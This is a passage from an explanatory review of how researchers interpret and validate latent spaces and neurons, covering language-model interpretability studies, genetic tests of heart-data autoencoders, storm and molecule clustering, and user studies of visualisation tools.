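*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the vectors in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

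They then changed the vector for the day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour the model predicted next. All the changes in the table were equally large.

| Change to the vector | Effect on the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Around the circle, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| In a random direction away from the circle | Less than 0.03 hours |
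| Away from the circle, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Away from the circle, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

The model represents the time of day and uses it, but along a direction that a plot of the circle leaves out. The small shifts within the plot are real, but they have practically no effect on the predicted time. Without the last two rows, one might suspect that changes of this size are too small to matter.

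Gupta and colleagues also looked for ordinary text that puts a vector between two days. They took 32,799 web excerpts ending in a day of the week and replaced the day with each of the other six. The preceding text moved all seven vectors together, so the gaps between days looked filled in a plain plot. Once they subtracted this shared movement, the vectors formed seven separate clusters. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the vector towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

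Earlier work had found that the output changes smoothly as one moves a vector around the circle. Gupta and colleagues also found this when they intervened at layer 28, near the output. When they intervened at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The smooth change therefore reflects the last few layers more than how the model represents days. However, separate states are easy to find for days of the week because there are only seven, and the researchers leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

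### Counting characters

The number of characters in a line of text has many more possible values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of individual characters, so it has to add up their lengths to work out how full the line is.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the vectors for different character counts lie along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, twist this curve so that the model can estimate how much room is left on the line. The model then arranges its estimates so that a flat boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't. This account describes how the model uses the curve in a specific calculation, which a plot of the curve could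 not establish.

They confirmed the account with interventions and also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the model's counting. Misleading inputs like these are a useful addition to interventions because the model reaches the resulting state by itself, so the objection about unnatural internal values doesn't apply.

### When the meaning changes with the dataset

A direction can also appear to mean different things in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the language model BERT a large set of sentences and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in its final layer. These sentences seemed to share a clear theme, but the sentences that most activated the same neuron in other datasets did not share it.

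Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of how much a sentence is about sport and how formal it is. In a collection of equally formal news reports, the sentences that activate it most will all be about sport. In a collection of letters that never mention sport, they will all be formal. A description based on either dataset would fit that dataset but miss the other property.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to the small part of possible English that each common text collection covers. They recommend using several datasets. The emoji "gender" direction failed for a similar reason when a student tried it on new emojis. An intervention doesn't remove the problem if the researcher runs it only on the dataset that suggested the name. In the example, raising the activation while the model reads news reports would also strengthen whatever the later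 layers do with formality, and a researcher who measured only sport would miss that effect.

### Whether single neurons are meaningful axes

Results such as the BERT illusion led many researchers to give up on reading single neurons. In late 2026, several studies argued that they had given up too soon on the neurons in language models' MLP blocks. Each of these neurons computes a number from a token's vector, applies a nonlinear function to it, multiplies a fixed output vector by the result, and adds the product to the token's vector. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the axes defined by the neurons would change what the network computes, which is not generally true of the axes of a latent space.

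*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

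*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because someone could know what each neuron does without knowing how millions of them work together.

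Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, offer a more direct test by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it adds the name "John". The neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture if we only listed the texts that activate it, even though its effect is simple.

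In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also switched neurons off and moved neuron outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. So a single neuron can be a meaningful axis yet explain only a small part of any one answer.

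In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen in this way steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much a model depends on its weakly active neurons. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the specialised blocks of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The smaller share does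 not make the larger model's answers easier to trace if a person has to read all of those neurons.

Other evidence is mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do, without training a second network. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. The best axes probably depend on the architecture. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image network, but after he added later architectural improvements and retrained it on the same data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret.

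## Checking a reading against evidence from outside the model

An intervention can show that a network uses a pattern, but the pattern may still not exist outside the network. Researchers can check this for artificial images because they know which factors produced each one. Nobody knows all the factors behind real hearts, storms or molecules, so interpreting a latent coordinate as a property of the heart requires evidence that was not used to train the model or make the plot. The cell-type labels in the dispute over single-cell plots did not meet this requirement because they came from clustering.

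Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, advise researchers to plan the check before they start. For example, researchers can't clearly test which features go with "vulnerability" until they replace the word with a measurable outcome, such as time to death. Chang, Tang and colleagues also recommend setting test data aside before any cleaning or modelling. They warn against choosing a model's settings because the results agree with prior knowledge, since that agreement can't then count as independent support.

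### Four kinds of outside evidence

The table lists four kinds of evidence, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it tests | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Whether the reading fits existing knowledge | An artefact may happen to look familiar |
| Held-out cohort | Whether the pattern recurs in other people or items | Both groups may share the same bias |
| Independent measurement | Whether the pattern goes with something the model never received | A third factor, such as age, may affect both |
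| New experiment | Whether changing the supposed cause has the predicted effect | The experiment may differ from the conditions in the data |

The order is only a guide. A pattern that recurs in thousands of people from another country may deserve more trust than a weak correlation with an independent measurement. Expert agreement also varies in scope. In the ovarian-cancer re-analysis, it covered the method but not the selected genes.

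### Heartbeats and genetic variants

Inherited genetic variants are good outside evidence about heartbeats because people have them from conception. *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, published in October 2025, uses them to test the latent coordinates of a VAE. The researchers trained the VAE on 1,048,778 median beats from a Boston hospital, without any genetic data. The VAE used 20 of its 30 available coordinates.

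They then encoded ECGs from 31,118 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ran a genome-wide association study (GWAS) on each coordinate. A GWAS tests variants across the genome one at a time. In simplified form, it fits

$$z_k = a + b\,g + c^\top u + \varepsilon$$

where g is the number of copies of the variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), u contains other influences such as age, sex and height, and ε is the remaining variation. If b clearly differs from 0, the coordinate tends to rise or fall with each extra copy. So many tests would produce a flood of false positives at the usual threshold of 0.05, so geneticists require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The researchers divided this by 20 to allow for the 20 coordinates.

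The latent coordinates were associated with 65 regions of the genome (loci). Eleven conventional ECG measures, such as the QT interval, were associated with 51 loci in the same data. Thirty-eight loci were in both sets, so 27 were found only with the latent coordinates and 13 only with the conventional measures. This is strong evidence that the latent space contains heritable information about the heart, including some that the conventional measures miss.

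It is much weaker evidence of new biology. Of the 65 loci, only one, near the gene *NRP1*, had no previously recorded link to ECG traits. To look for more, the researchers relaxed the threshold and found 46 candidates without such a link. They tested these in 18,987 participants whose data became available later. Six had an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05. If none of the 46 were real, about one would pass by chance, so the six are probably not all false, but any one of them could be. The other 40 may be false positives, or their effects may be too small to detect in the smaller group.

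As a negative control, the researchers computed genetic correlations between the latent coordinates and age, which genes do not determine. Only 2 of these 20 correlations exceeded 0.3 in absolute value, whereas all 220 correlations between the coordinates and conventional ECG measures did. Age is a fairly easy control because it has little genetic signal to correlate with. A heritable trait with no known connection to the heart would be a harder test.

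The genes chosen to represent the loci were unusually active in heart tissue, but this evidence is partly circular because the researchers considered the genes' known roles in the heart when choosing them. They first picked established heart-disease genes near each locus and, in some cases, searched the literature for the gene most strongly connected to heart function. A fairer test would use every gene near each locus.

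The genetic results are also better evidence about the latent space as a whole than about the name of any one coordinate. If another model learned a rotated version of the space, a variant associated with one coordinate here could be associated with several in that model. Common variants near the gene *CCT8* were associated with factor 7, but rare variants in the gene itself were associated with factor 11, which surprised the researchers.

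Some factor names have more specific support. The interpretation of factor 1, for example, fits both a conventional measurement and a genetic result. The factor has a correlation of 0.77 with the PQ interval, the time between the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex. It was also associated with rare variants in *SCN5A*, a gene with a well-established role in the heart's electrical activity.

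The researchers also tested how well the coordinates predicted ultrasound measurements of the heart, using ECGs that the prediction models had not been fitted to. Predictions from the latent coordinates correlated more strongly with 35 of the 38 measurements than predictions from conventional ECG measures did. This confirms that the coordinates contain information about the heart's structure, but the comparison is uneven because it sets 20 latent coordinates against heart rate and a few intervals.

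### Heart shapes from another dataset

The VAE in the genetics study received no disease labels, but an older model of heart shape did, which changes what counts as outside evidence. In *Explainable Anatomical Shape Analysis through Deep Hierarchical Generative Models*, Biffi, Cerrolaza and colleagues (2020) studied hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle thickens. They used three-dimensional outlines of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, at its fullest and at its most contracted.

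Biffi and colleagues used a hierarchical VAE with three levels of latent vectors, which had 2, 32 and 64 coordinates. The decoder starts from the top level, and the lower levels add detail. Because the top level has only two coordinates, it can be plotted without a projection. They trained the VAE together with a small classifier that predicts the disease from the top level alone.

The plot showed two clearly separate clusters, one of patients and one of healthy people. This is unsurprising because the model was trained with the labels, as with the brain recordings discussed earlier. The size of the gap between the clusters is also hard to interpret. Biffi and colleagues explain that the KL term pulls all the points together while the classification term pushes the groups apart, so the gap depends on the weights given to the two terms.

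Held-out hearts provide a better test. The classifier was right about all 200 hearts in a test set from the same collection. Without retraining, it was right about 36 of 40 hearts from a public dataset, identifying all 20 patients but classifying 4 of the 20 healthy hearts as diseased. In three of those four, the outline did not fully cover the tip of the ventricle, which may explain the errors. With only 20 healthy hearts, the true accuracy on healthy hearts could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. Still, the public dataset revealed a weakness that the larger internal test had missed.

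To find out what separated the clusters, Biffi and colleagues decoded 1,000 shapes from each and compared the averages. The greatest difference was in the septum, the wall between the two ventricles, which was thicker in the patients. This agrees with the clinical literature, but doctors define the disease by thickened muscle, so some thickening was bound to appear. The result is best seen as a check that the method can recover a known difference. Measuring the septum in the original outlines would show whether the decoder had exaggerated the thickening.

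Later work on heart shape also uses genetic evidence. In *Unsupervised ensemble-based phenotyping enhances discoverability of genes related to left-ventricular morphology*, Bonazzola, Ferrante and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on surface meshes of the left ventricle, without disease labels. They did 36 training runs with different settings and random seeds, then ran a GWAS on every latent coordinate from every run. They found 49 loci, 40 of them new for the left ventricle. Simpler methods also found half of these 40, 8 with conventional measures and another 12 with PCA.

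They then tested the 49 loci in 5,470 people they had set aside. The effect had the same direction for 47 of the loci, when chance would give about 25. The p-value was below 0.05 for 28 loci, and 7 met a stricter threshold that corrected for the 49 tests. The set as a whole is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence for many individual loci is modest.

Bonazzola and colleagues also counted how many runs found each locus. The loci of two well-known heart genes, *TTN* and *PLN*, appeared in 35 of the 36 runs, while a few loci appeared in only 3. The researchers consider the loci found in few runs the best argument for using many runs, because a single run would probably miss them. But these loci may instead be less reliable. Comparing how often they and the frequently found loci recur in the held-out group would help decide between these explanations.

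Their enrichment test also avoids the circularity in the heartbeat study, because they listed every gene that starts within 100,000 DNA letters of a locus, whatever its known function. The list contained more genes for the sarcomere, the contracting unit of muscle, than expected by chance (p = 0.009).

Both genetic studies drew their held-out participants from UK Biobank, so the results may not apply to other populations. *A review of self-supervised imaging phenotypes for genome-wide association studies* points out that cardiac models of this kind mostly learn from people of European ancestry and from still images. *Four-dimensional left ventricular motion clustering reveals cardiovascular phenotypes at population scale* addresses the reliance on still images by studying how the heart moves.

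### Storm simulations

Climate scientists can often check a cluster against where and when its members occur. Mooers, Pritchard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing storm resolving models and climates via unsupervised machine learning*, studied nine simulations of the atmosphere detailed enough to represent individual storms. They trained a VAE with 1,000 latent coordinates on vertical slices of tropical air, which showed how fast the air rose or sank at each point, and grouped the latent vectors by k-means.

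With three clusters, the researchers identified deep convection, shallow convection over the sea and shallow convection over land. Convection here means the rising and sinking of air that forms clouds and storms. The encoder did not receive the location of any slice, yet one cluster occurred mainly over land and the other two mainly over oceans. This geographic pattern is evidence from outside the model that the clusters reflect real differences within the simulations.

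The map is not fully independent evidence, however. Mooers and colleagues chose three clusters because a larger number usually split deep convection into groups that did not differ in vertical structure, intensity or geography. They therefore used geography both to choose the clustering and to support it. K-means did not use the map, so this can't explain the whole match. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the number of clusters in one part of the tropics and checking the map in another.

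They also used the clusters to measure how much the simulations differed. If a share π_k of one simulation's slices falls in cluster k, the distance between simulations A and B is

$$d(A,B) = \sum_k (\pi_k^A - \pi_k^B)\log\frac{\pi_k^A}{\pi_k^B}$$

For example, shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) give a distance of about 0.06, and identical shares give 0. Six of the nine simulations were similar to each other, while the other three differed from those six and from one another.

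To test whether these distances depended on the number of clusters, Mooers and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2 to 50 clusters, 15 times for each number. They then correlated the distances for each number of clusters with those for the next. With the VAE, the correlation approached 1 as the number of clusters grew, and the results were consistent above about 20 clusters. When they clustered PCA coordinates or the raw slices instead, the correlations were well below 1 and did not stabilise.

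A likely reason is that moving a narrow updraught slightly sideways changes many of the raw values, as with the shifted digits described earlier. PCA keeps much of this variation, while a convolutional encoder can learn to discard some of it. Mooers and colleagues don't test this explanation. A stable result may still be incorrect, and the results were most stable with many clusters, not with the three they interpret.

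"Green Cumulus", a rare type of shallow convection over semi-arid land, formed its own cluster in a simulation called SPCAM. The cluster's location overlapped almost completely with the regions where an earlier satellite study had found this type most often. The simulation also had strong heating from the ground and unusually unstable air near the surface at those places and times, although the VAE had received no data on either.

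The satellite map is an independent measurement of the real atmosphere, so it is better evidence than an expert's opinion that the cluster looks plausible. But any cluster of weather concentrated in semi-arid regions might match the map fairly well. A stronger test would measure how much the cluster overlaps with the map and compare that with the overlap for other dry-land conditions. Mooers and colleagues left a comparison of the nine simulations with observations to future work, so they could not tell whether the six similar simulations were more realistic than the three outliers.

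### Molecules in predictive networks

*LatentFlow*, the July 2026 chemistry tool that shows how molecules move between clusters, examines graph neural networks, which treat atoms as nodes and bonds as links. These networks need not be generative. The ones in its case studies predict a property of a molecule and have no decoder, so a chemist cannot decode a point between two clusters and has to inspect the real molecules nearby.

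One network learned to predict how well small molecules dissolve in water. Early in training, its clusters largely separated ring-shaped molecules from chain-shaped ones. By the end, the two kinds were mixed, and the plot showed a gradual change from high to low solubility. That gradient is not evidence from outside the model, because the network was trained to predict solubility. The tool can mark which molecules were in the training set, so a simple check would be whether the gradient also appears among molecules outside that set.

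A computational chemist then inspected two of the final clusters. The molecules in the less soluble one were larger and consistently contained halogen atoms such as chlorine, so the chemist concluded that size and halogens contributed to the separation. This is chemically sensible, since adding chlorine to a ring can greatly reduce solubility. But the network received each molecule's structure as input, and larger molecules may differ in other ways that it could have used. Comparing the network's predictions for pairs of molecules that differ by a single chlorine atom would test whether it uses chlorine, and measuring the solubility of new pairs in a laboratory would test whether chlorine does lower solubility.

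The other case study compared two networks that predict the selectivity of catalysts, one trained with a single three-dimensional shape per molecule and one with several. The first placed nearly all molecules with a particular phosphorus group in one cluster. The second spread them over several clusters, and its arrangement followed selectivity more closely. In earlier tests, the second network had also made smaller errors and generalised better to unfamiliar catalysts. These results are useful evidence from outside the plot, although the better predictions may not have come from the new arrangement.

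The chemist who carried out both case studies had also helped design the tool over five months, so the chemist's judgement is informed but not independent.

### Comparing the tests

The genetic tests are the strongest of these examples because they use a measurement that the model never received, correct for the number of tests and repeat the analysis in other people. The outside test of the heart-shape classifier is small, but the classifier could have failed it and partly did. The satellite comparison uses independent data but does not measure how much overlap to expect by chance. The chemical reading depends mostly on one expert finding it sensible.

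None of the studies includes a new experiment. Their evidence can link a latent pattern to genes, places or diagnoses, but nobody has changed the supposed cause and observed the result.

### Why experts tend to confirm what is known

Suppose a latent space contains five real patterns that experts already know, five real patterns that nobody has described, and ten artefacts, three of which happen to resemble known patterns. An expert who accepts only what fits existing knowledge will approve the five known patterns and three artefacts, but none of the five undescribed patterns.

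The effect is stronger if researchers adjust the model until the expert recognises something. Decoded heartbeats that match textbook cardiology, as in the electrocardiogram performance study, are still useful, because a model that failed to recover well-known effects would be suspect. But recovering those effects is weak evidence that an unfamiliar pattern in the same model is real.

*Latent Space Explorer* (Kwon, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of evaluation by domain experts. The tool displays the latent space of an autoencoder trained on ECGs and heart MRIs from UK Biobank. Users can select groups of people in a t-SNE plot, decode a typical heart for each group and move between groups.

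Two cardiologists tried the tool in a video call of about 90 minutes, while one of the researchers operated it. They found it intuitive overall and suggested using it to train doctors, but they had difficulty interpreting the scatterplot and using the functions for changing latent coordinates and interpolating between groups. Their feedback concerned the tool's usefulness and did not test whether any particular pattern in the latent space was real.

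Kwon and colleagues also describe a scenario, developed with cardiologists, in which an imaginary doctor uses the tool. She finds that men have larger hearts and that women have better function in the right ventricle. The second finding agrees with published research, so she becomes more confident that the system can make accurate predictions. Her confidence goes further than the evidence allows, because a model can reproduce a known average difference between men and women and still make poor predictions for individual patients.

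Expert recognition works better in another part of the scenario. The doctor notices an isolated group of points, decodes it and sees an unreadable heart image, which suggests that the scans failed. She could confirm this by opening the original scans. Experts are well placed to identify such faults because they can quickly check their judgement against the raw data.

### Testing an unfamiliar pattern

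To check a reading of an unfamiliar pattern, researchers need a prediction that could turn out to be false. A possible example comes from Biffi and colleagues, who also applied their method to the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, in people with Alzheimer's disease. Patients whose latent vectors lay close to the healthy group had shrinkage mainly in the tail of the hippocampus, while those further away had shrinkage throughout.

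The analysis used one point in time for each person, so the plot could show a disease that starts in the tail and spreads, but it could equally show different patients with different patterns of damage. To test whether the disease spreads from the tail, researchers could keep the encoder fixed and predict that patients with shrinkage there will later lose volume elsewhere. They would then measure the volumes directly in later scans, because a decoded shape might repeat the model's error.

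The study would also need healthy people of the same age, since ageing may shrink the hippocampus too. It would need a simple prediction for comparison, for example one based on the total volume at the first scan. If that predicted later shrinkage equally well, the position in the latent space would add nothing. The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would count as support.

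Even a successful forecast would not establish the cause, so experiments are needed to test it. The researchers who studied heartbeat genetics propose following up their new genes in human heart cells grown from stem cells and in animals such as zebrafish. If altering *NRP1* changed the electrical activity of those cells or the animals' hearts, this would support the link between the gene and the ECG. Testing the latent coordinate itself would be harder, because an encoder trained on human ECGs may not work on recordings from a fish. The researchers would first have to translate the coordinate into something measurable in both species, such as the duration of a wave.

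## Testing whether people understand the model better

Outside evidence can confirm one reading of a latent space, but other people who use the same plot may still misunderstand the model. Researchers have to test users to find out whether they do, and the result depends on what the test measures.

### What user studies measure

Most studies of these tools record satisfaction, confidence, task success or correct predictions. The table shows how these measures differ for a tool that explains a digit classifier.

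| Measure | Example | How to score well without understanding the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Agreeing that the explanation was helpful | Enjoy a fast, attractive tool |
| Confidence | Feeling sure of an answer | Trust a plot that looks clearer than the data are |
| Task success | Turning a 7 into a 9 with the tool's sliders | Use trial and error |
| Correct prediction | Saying how the classifier will label a new image | Give the true label, which a good classifier usually gives too |

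The most direct measure of understanding is how accurately participants predict what the model will do, but their scores also depend on the test images. Someone who simply reads each digit will match the classifier 90% of the time if it is right about 90% of the images, but only 50% of the time if it is wrong about half of them.

Another good measure is whether people can name the features that a classifier relies on. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) chose this measure in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* instead of asking people whether a classifier was fit for use. In their pilot studies, people had approved a classifier even when they knew it was biased.

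### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Earlier researchers measured understanding by interviewing users and counting their true and false statements about a model, which takes a lot of work. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, introduced a test for generative models that a computer can score. Unlike the disentanglement measures, it doesn't require knowing the true factors behind the data.

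The user sees a decoded item, a target and a control for each latent coordinate. Moving a slider changes the latent vector z, and the decoder g immediately redraws the item. The user succeeds when the item is close enough to the target x′:

$$d(g(z), x') \le \varepsilon$$

For images, the distance d was roughly the share of active pixels on which the two pictures differed. The limit ε was 0.1 for artificial data and 0.25 for handwritten digits. People who had not reached the target could move on after 30 or 45 seconds. The researchers recorded how many targets people reached, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how difficult they found the task. They also added up the error over time, which gives a low total if someone gets close to the target quickly.

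They used the white shapes of dSprites, the digits of MNIST, and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. For dSprites and Sinelines, they compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a generator whose five controls were the true factors, such as size and rotation. For MNIST, they added three models designed to separate factors. These were InfoGAN, a type of GAN; β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between coordinates; and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE, which was trained with digit labels and had a control for choosing the digit.

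Thirty paid online workers did the test on artificial data, 15 for each dataset. Every worker used all three models. Another 105 workers did the test on MNIST, 15 per model. The table gives the results for models with five coordinates.

| Data | Model | Targets reached | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 75% | 4.2 |
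| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 83% | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% | 3.4 |

On the artificial data, people did best with the most disentangled model and worst with the most entangled one. The MNIST results are less certain. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they required a p-value below 0.00011. The overall difference between the MNIST models met this threshold for error over time, but not for the share of targets reached (p = 0.0003). Users of the semi-supervised model also had an unusual advantage because they could select the right digit directly.

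The researchers excluded anyone who reached none of the seven MNIST targets. They kept only 42% of the people who tried an autoencoder with ten coordinates, but 88% of those who tried a semi-supervised model of the same size. These exclusions probably made the hardest models look easier than they were.

### Why the single-dimension task failed

Another 60 workers did a simpler task on the artificial data. They saw an item and guessed whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, using traversals or groups of example items. This task did not reliably distinguish between the models. With example items from Sinelines, people were right 81% of the time for the entangled autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors.

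Interviews with three people who tried the tasks suggest why. They compared the item with the examples and picked the group that looked most similar, without working out what the coordinate did. This was sometimes very easy for the autoencoder, because its high and low examples varied little. Some of the true factors were almost impossible to judge this way. For instance, a sine wave shifted by nearly a full cycle looks the same as one hardly shifted. Ratings of confidence and understanding were almost identical for all the models, so they would not have revealed the problem.

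Interactive reconstruction makes people use all the coordinates together. If one slider changes both size and rotation, correcting the size spoils the rotation, and the user has to go back and fix it. Someone who knows what each slider does can often set them all in a single pass.

In another study, ten students thought aloud as they worked on MNIST. With five coordinates, at least four of the five participants wrote similar labels for the semi-supervised model's digit control and for its rotation slider. No autoencoder slider received a label from more than one person. Such independent agreement is better evidence that people understand a model than a high rating is.

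People can reach a target without understanding the model. The students often moved one slider at a time and watched whether the displayed match percentage rose. None of the ten students found the autoencoder comprehensible, yet the online workers reached 38% of their targets with it. Asking users to predict a slider's effect before they move it would test their understanding more directly.

A model that can draw fewer different images might also make targets easier to find by chance, but this can't explain all the results. People reached more targets with the semi-supervised model than with the ordinary β-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised model reproduced digits more accurately, which suggests that it could draw a wider range of them.

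### How many sliders people can handle

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) used a similar task to compare interfaces instead of models. They asked 138 people to recreate faces generated by StyleGAN2 using one to ten sliders, each controlling a principal component. They left out the match percentage because some of the earlier participants had watched it instead of the sliders.

Each additional slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19% and the number of switches between sliders by 27%. People also took longer and finished further from the target. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

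That advice is sensible for similar interfaces, but the study can't separate the effect of an extra slider from the effect of a harder target, because each added slider also gave the target one more difference from the starting face. The number of sliders always increased during each half of the session, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results.

Half of the tasks used "filmstrip" sliders, which had five preview images along their length. People made fewer moves with these and overshot the target less often, but they were not significantly faster or more accurate. Of the 51 people who commented on the two designs, 37% preferred the filmstrips and 8% the plain sliders. Looking only at preferences would therefore have suggested a larger benefit than the performance measures show.

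In 2026, Li and colleagues used the same kind of task to compare LatentGandr with the filmstrip interface, as described earlier. They conclude that LatentGandr improves users' understanding of the latent space, but they did not test whether users could predict what a control would do. The 2022 and 2026 studies each used one kind of generator, so neither repeated the 2021 comparison of entangled and disentangled models. The evidence for that comparison still comes from small models and 15 people per condition.

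### LAPEX: exploring a classifier through a VAE

LAPEX, a tool that Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, introduced in June 2026, uses a VAE as a generative proxy for an image classifier. They train β-VAEs with different values of β and different numbers of coordinates on the classifier's training data, then choose one that balances several checks:

- **Image quality:** how closely the reconstructions match the originals, and how realistic they look as a group.
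- **Agreement:** how often the classifier gives a reconstruction the same label as the original, and how similar the explanations of the two predictions are.
- **Arrangement:** whether the distances among three random items have the same order in the VAE's latent space as in the classifier's outputs.

These checks are useful, but they use real images, so they give little information about empty parts of the latent space, where there is no original to compare with the decoded image.

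LAPEX displays the real images as points on a plane and can fill the space between them with a grid of decoded images. If the latent space has more than two dimensions, the axes of the grid are the first two principal components of the latent vectors. The decoder turns each grid position into an image, and the classifier labels it. Each cell's colour shows the label, and a stronger colour means higher confidence. The user can also pick two cells and move a slider between them to see where the label changes.

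The grid looks tidier than the scatterplot because each cell has only one colour. But with 16 latent coordinates, it shows only a flat slice where the other 14 components are zero. Two real coats could appear in the same cell but differ greatly along the third component, and the classifier might give them different labels, an overlap that the grid hides.

Nothing guarantees that interpolations between real items stay within a relevant part of the data distribution. Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge this, although they earlier claim that interpolations always do. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to treat a boundary in the grid as a hypothesis and check it on real images.

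### Sixteen people compare LAPEX with t-SNE

Vanbrabant and colleagues tested LAPEX with 16 researchers from their institute, all with a background in computer science. Each person used LAPEX on one dataset and a static t-SNE plot on another, in varying order. The datasets were MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. The VAE had two coordinates and a β of 16 for MNIST, and 16 coordinates and a β of 8 for FashionMNIST.

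| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find and explain the boundary between two classes, such as 1 and 7 | No significant difference in scores |
| Explain how to change an image so that the classifier gives another label, such as 9 instead of 7 | 63% with t-SNE, 90% with LAPEX |
| Rank three pairs of classes by similarity | No significant difference in scores |
| Say where to trust the classifier, given three regions of the plot | Nine people trusted an empty region more with LAPEX |

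The improvement on the counterfactual task is promising but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 52 percentage points. The p-value is about 0.03, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the three scored tasks.

The standardised effect was 0.63, and with 16 people the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.75 or more. The result may still be true, but small studies that find a significant difference tend to overestimate its size. Detecting an effect of 0.63 with 80% probability would take about 22 people, and detecting an effect half that size would take about 80.

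It is also unclear how much the higher score reflects understanding of the classifier. LAPEX lets users watch a 7 turn into a 9 and see the predicted label at each step, so they can read much of the answer from the screen. They could also answer from general knowledge of how a 7 differs from a 9. To test the explanations, the researchers could make the proposed changes to new images of a 7 and run the classifier on them.

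Participants' confidence and satisfaction ratings did not follow their scores. Average confidence in the answers was 3.9 out of 5 with t-SNE and 3.8 with LAPEX, and median satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.76 with t-SNE and 0.74 with LAPEX. The eight people who used t-SNE second were significantly more confident on the boundary task with t-SNE, although scores on that task did not differ significantly. Vanbrabant and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to the clearer gaps between clusters, which t-SNE can exaggerate. One of their design guidelines says that people performed better with t-SNE on this task, but the test results don't support that claim.

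### Two plots of different things

Besides interactivity, the two interfaces differed in the data they represented: the t-SNE plot showed the classifier's output activations, while the VAE encoded the images themselves. Output activations largely determine the predicted label, so items with the same label should form clear groups. A VAE trained without labels may place a coat near a pullover because the pictures look alike, even if the classifier easily distinguishes them.

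This affects the boundary task most. People using t-SNE saw a plot of the classifier's outputs, while people using LAPEX saw a plot of image similarity with the classifier's labels added. If the VAE layout made the task harder, that could have offset a benefit from the interactive features and left no significant difference. On the counterfactual task, the gain could come from the grid, the interpolation slider or the different layout.

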